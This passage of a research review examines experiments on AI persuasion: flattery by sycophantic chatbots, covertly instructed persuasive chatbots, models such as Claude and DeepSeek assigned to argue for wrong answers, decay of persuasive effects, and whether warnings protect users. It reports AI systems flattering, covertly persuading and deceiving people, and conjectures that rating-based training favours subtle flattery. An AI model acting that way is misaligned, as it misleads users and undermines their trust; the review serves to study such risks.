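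Laboratory experiments on flattery are better evidence, because they compare similar groups. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers in Hong Kong, gave people a department store leaflet that praised their taste in clothes. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes. The researchers suspected that people could hold two attitudes to the store at once, a considered opinion that took account of the ulterior motive and a quick, automatic one that didn't.

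A summary by the researchers' university, HKUST (2010), describes three experiments. In one, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store. They answered much more favourably than people who could take their time, which suggests that recognising the flattery corrected the first reaction without erasing it. In another, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Those who chose straight away were close to indifferent, with 54 per cent taking the flattering store's coupon, but 80 per cent of those who chose three days later took it.

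This is the opposite of natural decay. If Chan and Sengupta are right, the pleasant feeling outlasted the conscious correction, much as people may go on relying on a claim after accepting that it was false. A researcher who measured only the immediate choice would have concluded that seeing through flattery protects people. But the experiments were fairly small. One had 55 participants, according to HKUST, and at that size a 26-percentage-point gap is only just larger than chance could plausibly produce.

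When participants in the third experiment were given bad news about the store, such as high prices and a limited range, their considered opinions of it fell but their automatic ones did not. People who had written about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet responded less to the flattery, while those who had written about something they wanted to change responded more. This is worrying for chatbots, since many people turn to them when they feel bad about themselves.

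A leaflet gives every reader the same flattery once. A chatbot can praise something the user has just written, which might be more effective, but it can also do so forty times a week, which might be so annoying that even the user's automatic reaction becomes negative. The experiments can't settle which matters more, but they do show that people who say they noticed the flattery haven't necessarily resisted it. People's own reports may mislead in the same way when a label tells them about the flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) states its main finding in its title.

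People also tend to think that persuasion works mainly on others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. According to Scientific American, most of us consider ourselves good at telling sincere compliments from insincere ones, just as most drivers rate themselves above average. Suppose a woman reads a news story about chatbots that overpraise business plans. She believes the story but assumes it doesn't apply to her, because she thinks her own plan really is excellent. She knows that chatbots overpraise as well as the informed user in the simulation does, but she reads her own chatbot's replies as the unsuspecting user would.

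### Why people argue less with a machine

In the forewarning experiments, warnings apparently protected people by getting them to think of counter-arguments, so it would matter a lot if people argued less with a chatbot than with a person. In the experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote the replies for both groups, with instructions to argue against whatever the person thought.

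People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI is hard to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its developers have fixed its position in advance. People enjoy arguing partly because they might win, so they see little point in arguing with something they think can't change its mind. But arguing also protects people from persuasion by reminding them why they hold their views, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

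Three further experiments support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI was open to persuasion, and again when they asked people to try to persuade their partner. It also shrank when people received a one-way message, presumably because nobody in either group could argue back.

In a debate experiment reported by Reason magazine, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. This evidence is weaker because participants guessed what they were debating, and finding an argument impressive might have changed their guess. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more receptive to an opposing political view when they think it comes from AI.

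Knowing that a message comes from an AI can thus make people easier to influence. The finding is limited because it compares an AI with a human arguing the same case, and few people have much at stake in when they exercise. It is also little evidence of how users respond when they learn that an AI has a hidden aim. But it does suggest that a label saying only "AI" could lower resistance, because it doesn't include what the system is trying to do.

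### When the system changes

The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model is safe largely because she knows every strategy the chatbot might use and needs to estimate only how often it flatters. The ceiling of 1 in 99 no longer holds if the chatbot does something she hasn't considered.

Suppose a user has learned that flattering chatbots agree with everything. The developer then releases a version that criticises her spelling and her choice of font but still praises every plan she has. Because she took constant agreement as the sign of a flatterer, a single criticism convinces her that this version is honest. She now trusts it more than she would if she had never learned about flattery. The developer needn't have planned this. If users give low ratings to obvious flattery and high ratings to the subtle kind, training a model on those ratings will tend to produce subtle flattery. This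 is a conjecture about incentives, and there is little evidence that developers' choices have made users' knowledge out of date in this way. Still, Noshin and colleagues found users who compared successive releases of ChatGPT and reported that it had become more agreeable, so the behaviour that users need to recognise does change.

A system's behavior can also change within a single conversation. MIT Sloan describes a study of employees at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. The more they challenged it, the more it defended its original answer. Some of the Reddit users test for sycophancy by asking a question in different ways and watching whether the chatbot reverses itself. That test makes sense for a chatbot that gives way too easily, but it would mislead them about one that keeps defending a wrong answer, because that chatbot would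 pass.

Salespeople also change their methods, but their customers can warn one another. This is harder for chatbot users because a chatbot can use a different approach with each of them in private.

### Pushing back, checking and leaving

Even if these arguments are right, knowledge can still help. The informed judge can't be pushed beyond 60 convictions, and the informed chatbot user spirals in fewer than 1.5 per cent of conversations instead of as many as half. Tomaino's participants were reluctant to argue out of habit, but they argued more after one sentence of information led them to think there was some point in it.

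DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found something similar in a survey experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and the transcripts show that people who saw the message argued back more. The result gives both sides some support, because the warning increased resistance, as optimists predict, but 72 per cent of the effect remained. Since the chatbot was correcting errors, the people who resisted stayed further from the truth.

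The flattery model's biggest omission is that real users can look things up. When the factual sycophant flatters in every reply, its facts tend to push an unsuspecting user further into error once she is more than 71 per cent sure of the falsehood. If she also reads one impartial fact elsewhere for each fact from the chatbot, that threshold rises to about 92 per cent. With two impartial facts for each of the chatbot's, there is no threshold, and on balance the evidence moves her towards the truth however sure she has become. This works even if she knows nothing about sycophancy.

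Many people already check chatbots' answers against other sources. The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied compared ChatGPT's answers with search results, books and rival chatbots, and one advised checking at least three independent sources. Consulting a second chatbot helps less if its developer also trained it to please users. Users can also end the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than it looks. One reason is that, outside a study, no experimenter keeps people in the conversation for a hundred rounds.

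## How long AI persuasion lasts when nothing is revealed

A chatbot's influence on a user usually shrinks over time, even if she suspects nothing and nobody tells her anything. This limits how much good a disclosure can do. If 60 per cent of an effect disappears within a month anyway, even a fully effective disclosure removes only the remaining 40 per cent after that.

### Follow-ups from two weeks to ten months

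In the best-known early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Experiments on political opinions have since found the effect fading much more.

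For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers re-contacted people a month after they had discussed a British political issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of the immediate persuasive effect that remained was 36 per cent for conversations on ten issues and 42 per cent for conversations on a much wider set, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual topics. Both figures cover only people who answered both times. Participants had received a debrief at the end of the first session, so some of the loss may reflect what they learned from it.

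*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has a much longer follow-up. Participants rated a British policy proposal, then chatted about it by text with an AI or with a human persuader, such as a debating champion or a professional canvasser. The researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated the same proposals again.

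Among those who returned, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Nearly a third of participants did not return, but return rates were similar in the AI and human groups, and the AI's effect was still larger than the humans' after adjustments for dropout. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

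They argue that participants who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would not still be doing so months later. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was ever a real change of mind.

In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed Americans for eighteen weeks after they read arguments from GPT-3.5, an older model, for legalizing the buying and selling of kidneys. Participants rated the idea on a nine-point scale before and after a few short exchanges with the chatbot. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

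| Time since the conversation | People remaining | Effect compared with the control group (SD) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 632 | 0.42 | Yes |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 | No |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 | No |

Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change lasted. At eighteen weeks, people who had talked to the chatbot were still more favourable than before the conversation (4.27 against 3.95), while the control group had not changed. But this does not establish that the two groups differed, and the direct comparison in the table found no clear difference. That comparison is also too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared. Only 85 members of the control group were left, which gives a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so the true effect could have been zero or nearly as large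 as on the first day.

Two experiments found no decay after two weeks, but neither could rule out a moderate amount. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* used conversations with an AI to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The gain was about the same size after fourteen days (a retention ratio of 1.02), but the confidence interval is also consistent with losing about half of it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a shift in moral judgements that looked larger after two weeks than at first. Only about 50 people took part, and their judgements also drifted upwards on the topics they had discussed with a neutral chatbot. The gap between the persuasive and neutral chatbots was 0.107 on the researchers' index at first and 0.128 after two weeks, a difference well within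 the range of chance.

### Working out a half-life

The share of an effect left after one month is hard to compare with the share left after ten. Converting each to a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half, makes them comparable if we assume exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what remains in each equal period.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Before the main experiment, they ran a side test with 4,423 people on a chatbot platform they had built. Some participants used a chatbot instructed to argue that social media benefits mental health, without revealing this aim. The others used one that gave both sides. The researchers gave everyone an incentive to discuss the subject.

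On an index of five questions, the first group was 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than the second. Three weeks later the gap was 0.101 SD. With ln standing for the natural logarithm,

half-life = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(first effect ÷ later effect)

= 3 weeks × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.168 ÷ 0.101) ≈ 4.1 weeks.

Any two declining measurements give a half-life, whether or not the decay is exponential. These two points also fit a straight line that loses about 0.022 SD a week and reaches zero after seven and a half weeks, or a curve that drops to 0.101 SD within days and stays there permanently. All three give the same effect at three weeks, but after a year the exponential curve and the straight line predict almost no effect, while the third still predicts 0.101 SD.

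Chance error adds to the uncertainty. The researchers estimate that the effect fell by 0.072 SD over three weeks, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.146. This estimate uses a scale on which the initial effect is 0.173 rather than 0.168. The data are consistent with anything from no decay to a half-life of just over one week.

Velez and colleagues repeated the questions five more times, which allows a check on the prediction.

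| Weeks after the first survey | Measured effect (SD) | Effect predicted by a 4.1-week half-life (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

The prediction is never far from the measured effect, given that each measurement has a margin of error of about ±0.08 SD. But with margins that wide, curves with other shapes also fit the measurements. The effect stays around 0.07 SD between the fifth and eighth weeks, as if it had levelled off, and then the last measurement is the lowest of all.

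The starting point is also uncertain, because the first survey went out while the chatbots were still following their instructions, and some people may have discussed social media with them again after answering it. Between 52 and 66 per cent of people answered each survey, at nearly equal rates in the two groups. The researchers did not preregister the side test, and they compared the persuasive chatbot with a balanced one, which may itself have changed opinions. Four weeks is therefore a rough estimate for one topic on one platform.

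Comparing experiments suggests that the decay slows over time. If people kept 42 per cent of an effect each month (the higher of the two figures for GPT-4o), an effect of 12.9 points would fall below 0.2 points after five months (12.9 × 0.42⁵). But the comparison with expert persuaders found an effect of 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 0.4.

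One possible explanation is that part of the immediate effect lasts and the rest fades. If 15 per cent were permanent and the rest had a half-life of two weeks, 34 per cent of the effect would remain after one month and 15 per cent after ten months, close to what the two experiments found. However, the experiments used different models and participants, so this explanation is only a guess that fits their results.

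### Why some effects last longer

Psychologists have long argued that attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments than when they have responded to something superficial, such as an attractive speaker. This idea is part of the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Sheen expected chatbot conversations to have lasting effects because putting their views into words and answering objections makes people think hard.

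The comparison with expert humans partly tests the theory. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. People talking to the AI may therefore have had less chance to think critically about each claim, in which case its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. Instead, the AI kept about 14 per cent of its effect and the humans kept 5 per cent. But the estimate for the humans is so imprecise that they could have kept as much as a quarter, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

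*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* compares an AI tutor with a textbook as ways of correcting misconceptions. The AI tutor did better at first, but its advantage had shrunk two months later. Both groups still held more accurate beliefs than a control group. One explanation is that the tutor's relatable phrasing made the corrections feel easy to follow without changing how people understood the subject. Another is that both effects faded naturally at the same rate, which would also narrow the gap, as in the bus-lane example. The textbook's effect was relatively stable, however, which fits the first explanation somewhat better.

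Remembering the conversation doesn't seem to matter much. In a second experiment, with GPT-4o, Sheen asked people a week later how vividly they remembered the chat and tested whether they could recall an argument from it. The accuracy of their memories made no difference, so people may keep a conclusion after forgetting the argument for it. People with more vivid memories had changed their attitudes slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but this could be because a conversation is more memorable when it changes someone's mind.

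The evidence that stories persuade for longer than other arguments is weaker than it first appears. Sheen's chatbots used four styles, and after seven weeks only people who had heard a story about a kidney patient differed detectably from their starting point. But their change was 0.22 SD, compared with 0.19 SD for people who had heard about the benefits to society, and a test found no difference between the styles. By eighteen weeks, the change was 0.24 SD for the story and 0.25 SD for the benefits to society.

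Persuasion seems more likely to last when it concerns factual claims, though the evidence is not strong. Costello and colleagues' chatbot used evidence to answer people's specific reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and its effect lasted. In the social media test, people whose chatbots praised social media became less likely to think that scientists agree it is harmful. This effect fell from 0.19 SD at first to around 0.1 SD by the third week and stayed there through the eighth. Support for banning under-16s from social media did not change detectably at any point. However, the effect on another factual belief, that too much social media harms young people, held up less well, falling from 0.18 SD to 0.13 and then to between 0.04 and 0.09.

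Fact-heavy instructions also made GPT-4o and other models more persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but this finding covers only the immediate effect. A chatbot that persuades more people at first could still lose the same share of them within a month. The facts also needn't be true to persuade, since the same instructions made the most persuasive models less accurate.

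Effects on behaviour may not last as long as effects on attitudes. In another of the experiments with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

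This is good evidence that the donation effect faded, but poor evidence that effects on behaviour generally fade faster than effects on attitudes. The donation experiment had a different topic and persuasive strategy, and people who gave the first time may have felt they had done their share. Deciding again whether to give money is also a harder test than answering a repeated survey question, since someone can still think well of a charity and prefer to keep the pound.

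Persuasion may also affect people's choices for longer than it affects their beliefs. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people talked to animated AI characters about the environment, and 287 of them returned about two months later. The paper suggests that advice about packaging could affect a later choice between the same products without an equally lasting change in broader environmental beliefs. For example, a shopper might remember to avoid plastic wrapping when she sees it on the shelf, even if her opinions on climate change have returned to what they were before the conversation.

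## Whether people grow resistant over repeated encounters

The persuasive effect of a single conversation shrinks within weeks, but an assistant that people use every day can try to persuade them again. Its influence over a year depends partly on whether the tenth attempt works as well as the first. The most direct evidence comes from a quiz in which people had the same partner for ten questions and could not be sure it was telling the truth.

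### Ten questions with a partner who may be lying

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid Americans to answer ten two-choice questions online. Some were ordinary trivia, some asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise, and some paired the right answer with an invented one (which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh"?). Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 had a human partner, and 354 had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in 2024). Each pair discussed every question by text for at least two minutes. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

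The quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee.

People working alone answered 70 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. When the persuader was lying, compliance, the share of answers that matched what the persuader wanted, averaged 46 per cent with Claude and 35 per cent with humans.

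On the first of the ten questions, Claude's compliance rate was about 13 points above the humans'. It then fell by about 1 point with each further question, while the humans' rate stayed level. The decline was similar in a follow-up experiment, in which 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3 as the persuader, and questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek started about 7 points above the humans and lost about 0.8 points per question, so its lead had disappeared by the end. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so this comparison uses those from the first experiment.

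Nearly all of the clear decline came from questions where the AI lied. The last column of the table compares compliance before and after a quiz taker confidently resisted a lie.

| Persuader | Change in compliance per question, arguing for the wrong answer | Change per question, arguing for the right answer | Compliance before and after a confidently resisted lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 points | −0.45 (could be chance) | 72.6% → 60.5% |
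| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 points | −0.43 (could be chance) | 67.0% → 57.4% |
| Human | −0.03 (could be chance) | +0.24 (could be chance) | 60.0% → 59.1% (could be chance) |

A loss of 1.58 points per question is large relative to Claude's persuasive effect. People working alone chose the wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time, so only compliance above that level counts as persuasion. If compliance with Claude's lies fell in a straight line, it went from about 53 per cent on the first question to about 39 per cent on the tenth. The persuasive effect would then have shrunk from roughly 23 points to 9, a loss of about 60 per cent in half an hour. By the same rough method, Claude's effect when it told the truth shrank only from 20 points to 16. At the same rate of decline, the lies would have stopped working at around the sixteenth question, but the decline might equally have levelled off.

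This calculation also makes it less surprising that lying humans' influence stayed level. They raised the share of wrong answers only about 6 points above the share when people answered on their own, so their influence had little room to fall. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people learn faster about AI liars than about human ones.

### Did the quiz takers learn?

Suppose a quiz taker knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, but her AI partner insists that it was "Lassie Armstrong", the quiz's invented alternative. She now has reason to doubt its next claim, perhaps that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* (as Claude told one participant), and doing so would be learned discounting.

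Liu and colleagues looked for resistance by identifying times when a quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, compliance with Claude was 12 points lower, including on questions where Claude was telling the truth.

The researchers revealed the correct answers only in a debriefing at the end, so quiz takers couldn't learn from having been fooled on an earlier question. They could catch a lie only if they already knew the answer or could spot something wrong in the argument. Somebody who believed the story about the *Endeavour* would have trusted Claude no less afterward, and perhaps more. The 12-point drop is therefore a finding about people who saw through a lie, and it is little evidence of how being deceived affected the people who didn't notice.

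Part of the drop would have happened anyway. In a ten-question quiz, the questions after any given point come on average about five places later than the questions before it. At an average decline of 1 point per question, that accounts for about 5 of the 12 points. The "before" figure would also be too high if it covers only questions that came before someone's first confident refusal, because it would then leave out all confident refusals. But this selection effect should have distorted the figures for human persuaders as well, and those hardly changed, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

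Claude's lies lost influence faster than its truthful advice, which suggests that people didn't simply decide it was unreliable and ignore it from then on. They may have become better at judging individual claims. Alternatively, they may have trusted Claude less in general, but this mattered less when it agreed with them. A quiz taker who already thinks that Socrates' most famous student was Plato will answer "Plato" even if she distrusts the adviser who recommends it. The difference between lies and truths could also be due to chance. A rough reconstruction from the published figures suggests that the gap between Claude's two rates of decline is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and that DeepSeek's gap is within the range of chance.

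Habituation is the main rival explanation. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, much of it in emphatic terms such as "definitely", while the humans wrote 14. Quiz takers might simply have tired of Claude's style. Simple measures of repeated vocabulary don't support this, since Claude reused only slightly more of its earlier words than the humans did. But when the researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive turns of phrase in each conversation, it found an average of 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans. The count didn't adjust for length, so Claude's higher number may partly reflect that it wrote about five times as much as the humans.

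The stronger evidence against habituation alone is that people responded differently when Claude was right than when it was wrong, since boredom with its style should have affected them equally in both cases. Style and learning may also have worked together. People tend to believe confident speakers, but earlier experiments cited in the paper found that confidence can count against a speaker who turns out to be wrong.

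Fatigue seems a less likely cause, because people with human partners answered the same ten questions without becoming less compliant, although they had far less to read. Claude may also have argued less well by the tenth question, regardless of what the quiz taker had learned, because it kept the whole conversation in its memory from one question to the next.

Believing that one's partner is an AI does not seem to be enough to make people resistant. About half of the people with human partners wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance with lies showed no significant decline either. Claude's influence probably weakened more because of what it wrote than because of what people thought it was. However, this comparison involves only about 160 people on each side, and the human persuaders had little influence to lose.

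None of these analyses was among the five questions that the researchers preregistered, or publicly committed to before collecting the data. They write in the paper's summary that compliance falls "once the AI's unreliability is exposed", a firmer claim than exploratory work can support. The finding is more credible because the same pattern appeared with a second model and new participants. But the quiz made learning unusually easy, because half of the attempts were lies, some of the lies were absurd, and the participants knew from the start that their partner might mislead them.

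### Lies that are harder to catch

If people learn mainly from the errors they can see, a system whose errors are hard to see should keep its influence for longer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. The researchers showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation of why it was correct. The questions came from a collection of exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written a plausible argument for each of them. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7. The procedure included no feedback on which answers were right, and participants earned nothing extra for judging well.

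The average trust rating fell from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 towards the end. The statistical model estimates a decline of 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole session. That decline is distinguishable from zero but very small, given that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw only correct answers, so the decline could also be the result of spending 45 minutes rating explanations.

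Whether the previous answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the next explanation. This may simply be because people usually didn't catch the wrong answers, so they didn't become more wary. In the roughly 65 per cent of cases where people said their rating depended on the explanation, they rated wrong answers 4.53 and right answers 4.59.

Participants were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones on easy questions, where their trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On the hardest questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. This fits the quiz, where people became resistant after occasions when they already knew the answer. People have few such occasions when they ask a chatbot about a subject because they know nothing about it.

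Fan and colleagues also report that average trust on the next question was 4.1 after one "detected" attack and almost 2 after ten in a row. They conclude that repeated detection gradually erodes trust. However, they counted any rating of 1 to 3 for a wrong answer as a detection. Someone who dislikes AI and gives every explanation a 2 will appear to have detected ten attacks in a row, and will then give the next explanation a 2 as well. Most participants would never produce such a run, so the average after ten detections comes mainly from habitual low raters, and the figures would look much the same if nobody had learned anything.

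Participants also rated their general trust in AI before and after the 45-minute session, in which the assistant was wrong three times out of four. Most gave the same rating both times. About 10 per cent moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and about 11 per cent moved the other way, so average trust stayed roughly the same.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. The quiz takers could argue back and had money at stake in their answers, while the people rating explanations could only read and judge them. A trust rating also differs from a choice, so some participants might have ignored advice they had rated 4 out of 7.

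### From turn to turn and week to week

Resistance could also build up within one long conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues had people debate one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o took the opposite side. A language model then labelled each turn according to whether the speaker's position had shifted since the last one.

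People changed position less often as the debate went on. The share of turns with a shift fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and shifts were rare after the twentieth turn. Growing resistance could explain this decline, but so could the narrowing gap between participants and GPT-4o, which left less to disagree about. The average gap fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points on a five-point scale, mostly because GPT-4o changed its position.

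The later turns also come from a smaller and probably unusual group, because Jiang and colleagues required only five messages and the people still arguing after twenty turns had chosen to continue. The labels also counted any shift in opinion, including one that made a person more certain of her original view. Over the whole debate, people who talked to GPT-4o changed their opinions no more, within the margin of error, than people who read a single written statement. Since the chatbot had no clear advantage over the statement, its declining effect is weak evidence about whether a successful persuader would also lose its effect.

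Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed people for longer. In spring 2025, 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models. Each person discussed the same topic every time: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how strong their original arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their views.

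Most people gave similar second ratings from one week to the next, typically changing by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. If they had quickly become used to an AI's arguments, those ratings should have dropped sharply after the first week or two. People also mostly stayed convinced of their original arguments, even when they reported that a conversation had changed their views somewhat. So the study found no sign of rapid habituation, but it could easily have missed a slow decline. People may also settle into giving the same rating each week without thinking much about it.

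The design of Carrillo and colleagues' study makes it hard to conclude more. It had no control group. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 completed all four sessions, and anyone who came to find the chatbot tiresome or manipulative could easily drop out. The website also prompted people to challenge the model early in each conversation, with ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" This may have made them resistant from the first week, so their resistance had less room to grow later.

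### Eight months of being fooled and told so

No participants in these experiments were told immediately that they had been deceived. Companies do tell employees immediately when they test them with fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who clicks the link lands on a page explaining that the email was a test and how to recognise the next one. These exercises don't involve AI, but they provide the closest long-term evidence on repeated deception followed by immediate disclosure.

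*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* describes a trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one fake phishing email a month. The medical centre randomly divided them into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw some form of training. In the control group, those who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error, so they never learned that they had failed a test.

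The disclosures helped only a little. Across the ten different emails, an average of 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 points before rounding. UC San Diego titled its own account of the study *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Trained and untrained employees clicked on the holiday email at almost the same rate.

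By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once, up from 10 per cent after the first month, so many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones. This running total can only go up, so the increase does not mean that people were becoming more gullible. Monthly click rates would not measure learning any better, because they depended heavily on which email went out.

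The 1.7-point figure probably understates the effect on people who received a disclosure. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, so 44 per cent of the staff never saw it, and nobody had seen it before the first email. In any one month, only about a tenth of the staff clicked on a typical email. The figure is therefore closer to an intent-to-treat effect, which includes people who never saw the training.

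More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed the training in fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues say they cannot rule out that people who finish optional training are more careful to begin with. Employees who completed more of the non-interactive pages were more likely to click again.

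Every employee also had to take a general security course once a year, but those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, which sent test emails to 14,000 employees of another organisation over fifteen months, found that trained employees did slightly worse than untrained ones. A later, smaller study by the same team found a small benefit from training, but employees who only received emails warning of consequences for failing a future test did just as well. The training may have helped by reminding employees that somebody was trying to fool them.

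These numbers do not transfer directly to chatbots. A busy nurse decides whether to click in a second or two, often with no reason to think about fraud, whereas a chatbot user may spend twenty minutes considering an argument. Each phishing email also appeared to come from a different sender, such as the human resources department or a document-sharing service, so employees could not learn to distrust a particular source. They had to recognise the trick itself in a new form, which is what persuasion knowledge is supposed to make possible. Someone who uses the same assistant every day has the easier task of remembering that it misled her last time.

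## Whether a label or warning protects people beforehand

A company or government can warn everybody in advance that an assistant might mislead them, including people who would never have noticed by themselves. Five research teams published tests of such labels or warnings in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Two teams found that a short warning removed between a quarter and a half of a chatbot's persuasive effect. The other three found that a label or warning made no clear difference.

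Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026) had Americans read an argument for a policy and varied what they told readers about its author. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026) gave people a writing tool whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of an issue. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a flattering chatbot. Orchinik and Rand studied chatbots that argued about politics, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026) studied one that argued about economics.

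| Experiment | People | What the notice told them | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | An "expert AI model" wrote this | Read one argument for a policy | No detectable change in persuasion |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 (1,097 in the experiment with warnings) | The writing assistant is biased | Wrote a short essay with autocomplete | No detectable reduction |
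| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 | The chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong | Discussed a personal conflict for eight turns | Trust fell, but views of the conflict did not clearly change |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade, and may give one side | Discussed a political question for at least three exchanges | 48% less attitude change |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Discussed an economic misconception for three rounds | 28% less attitude change |

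The experiments differ in the notice, the task and the kind of influence, so comparing any two can't show which difference mattered. Some of the results may only appear to conflict, because a few experiments were too imprecise to detect a modest benefit.

### What the experiments could have missed

The next table shows the results, where possible, as the share of the persuasive effect that each notice removed. A negative number means the notice made people slightly easier to persuade. The first two rows are conversions from published figures. For example, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.11 points, which is about 1 per cent of the 9.74 points that the average message moved people.

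| Notice | Share of the effect removed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
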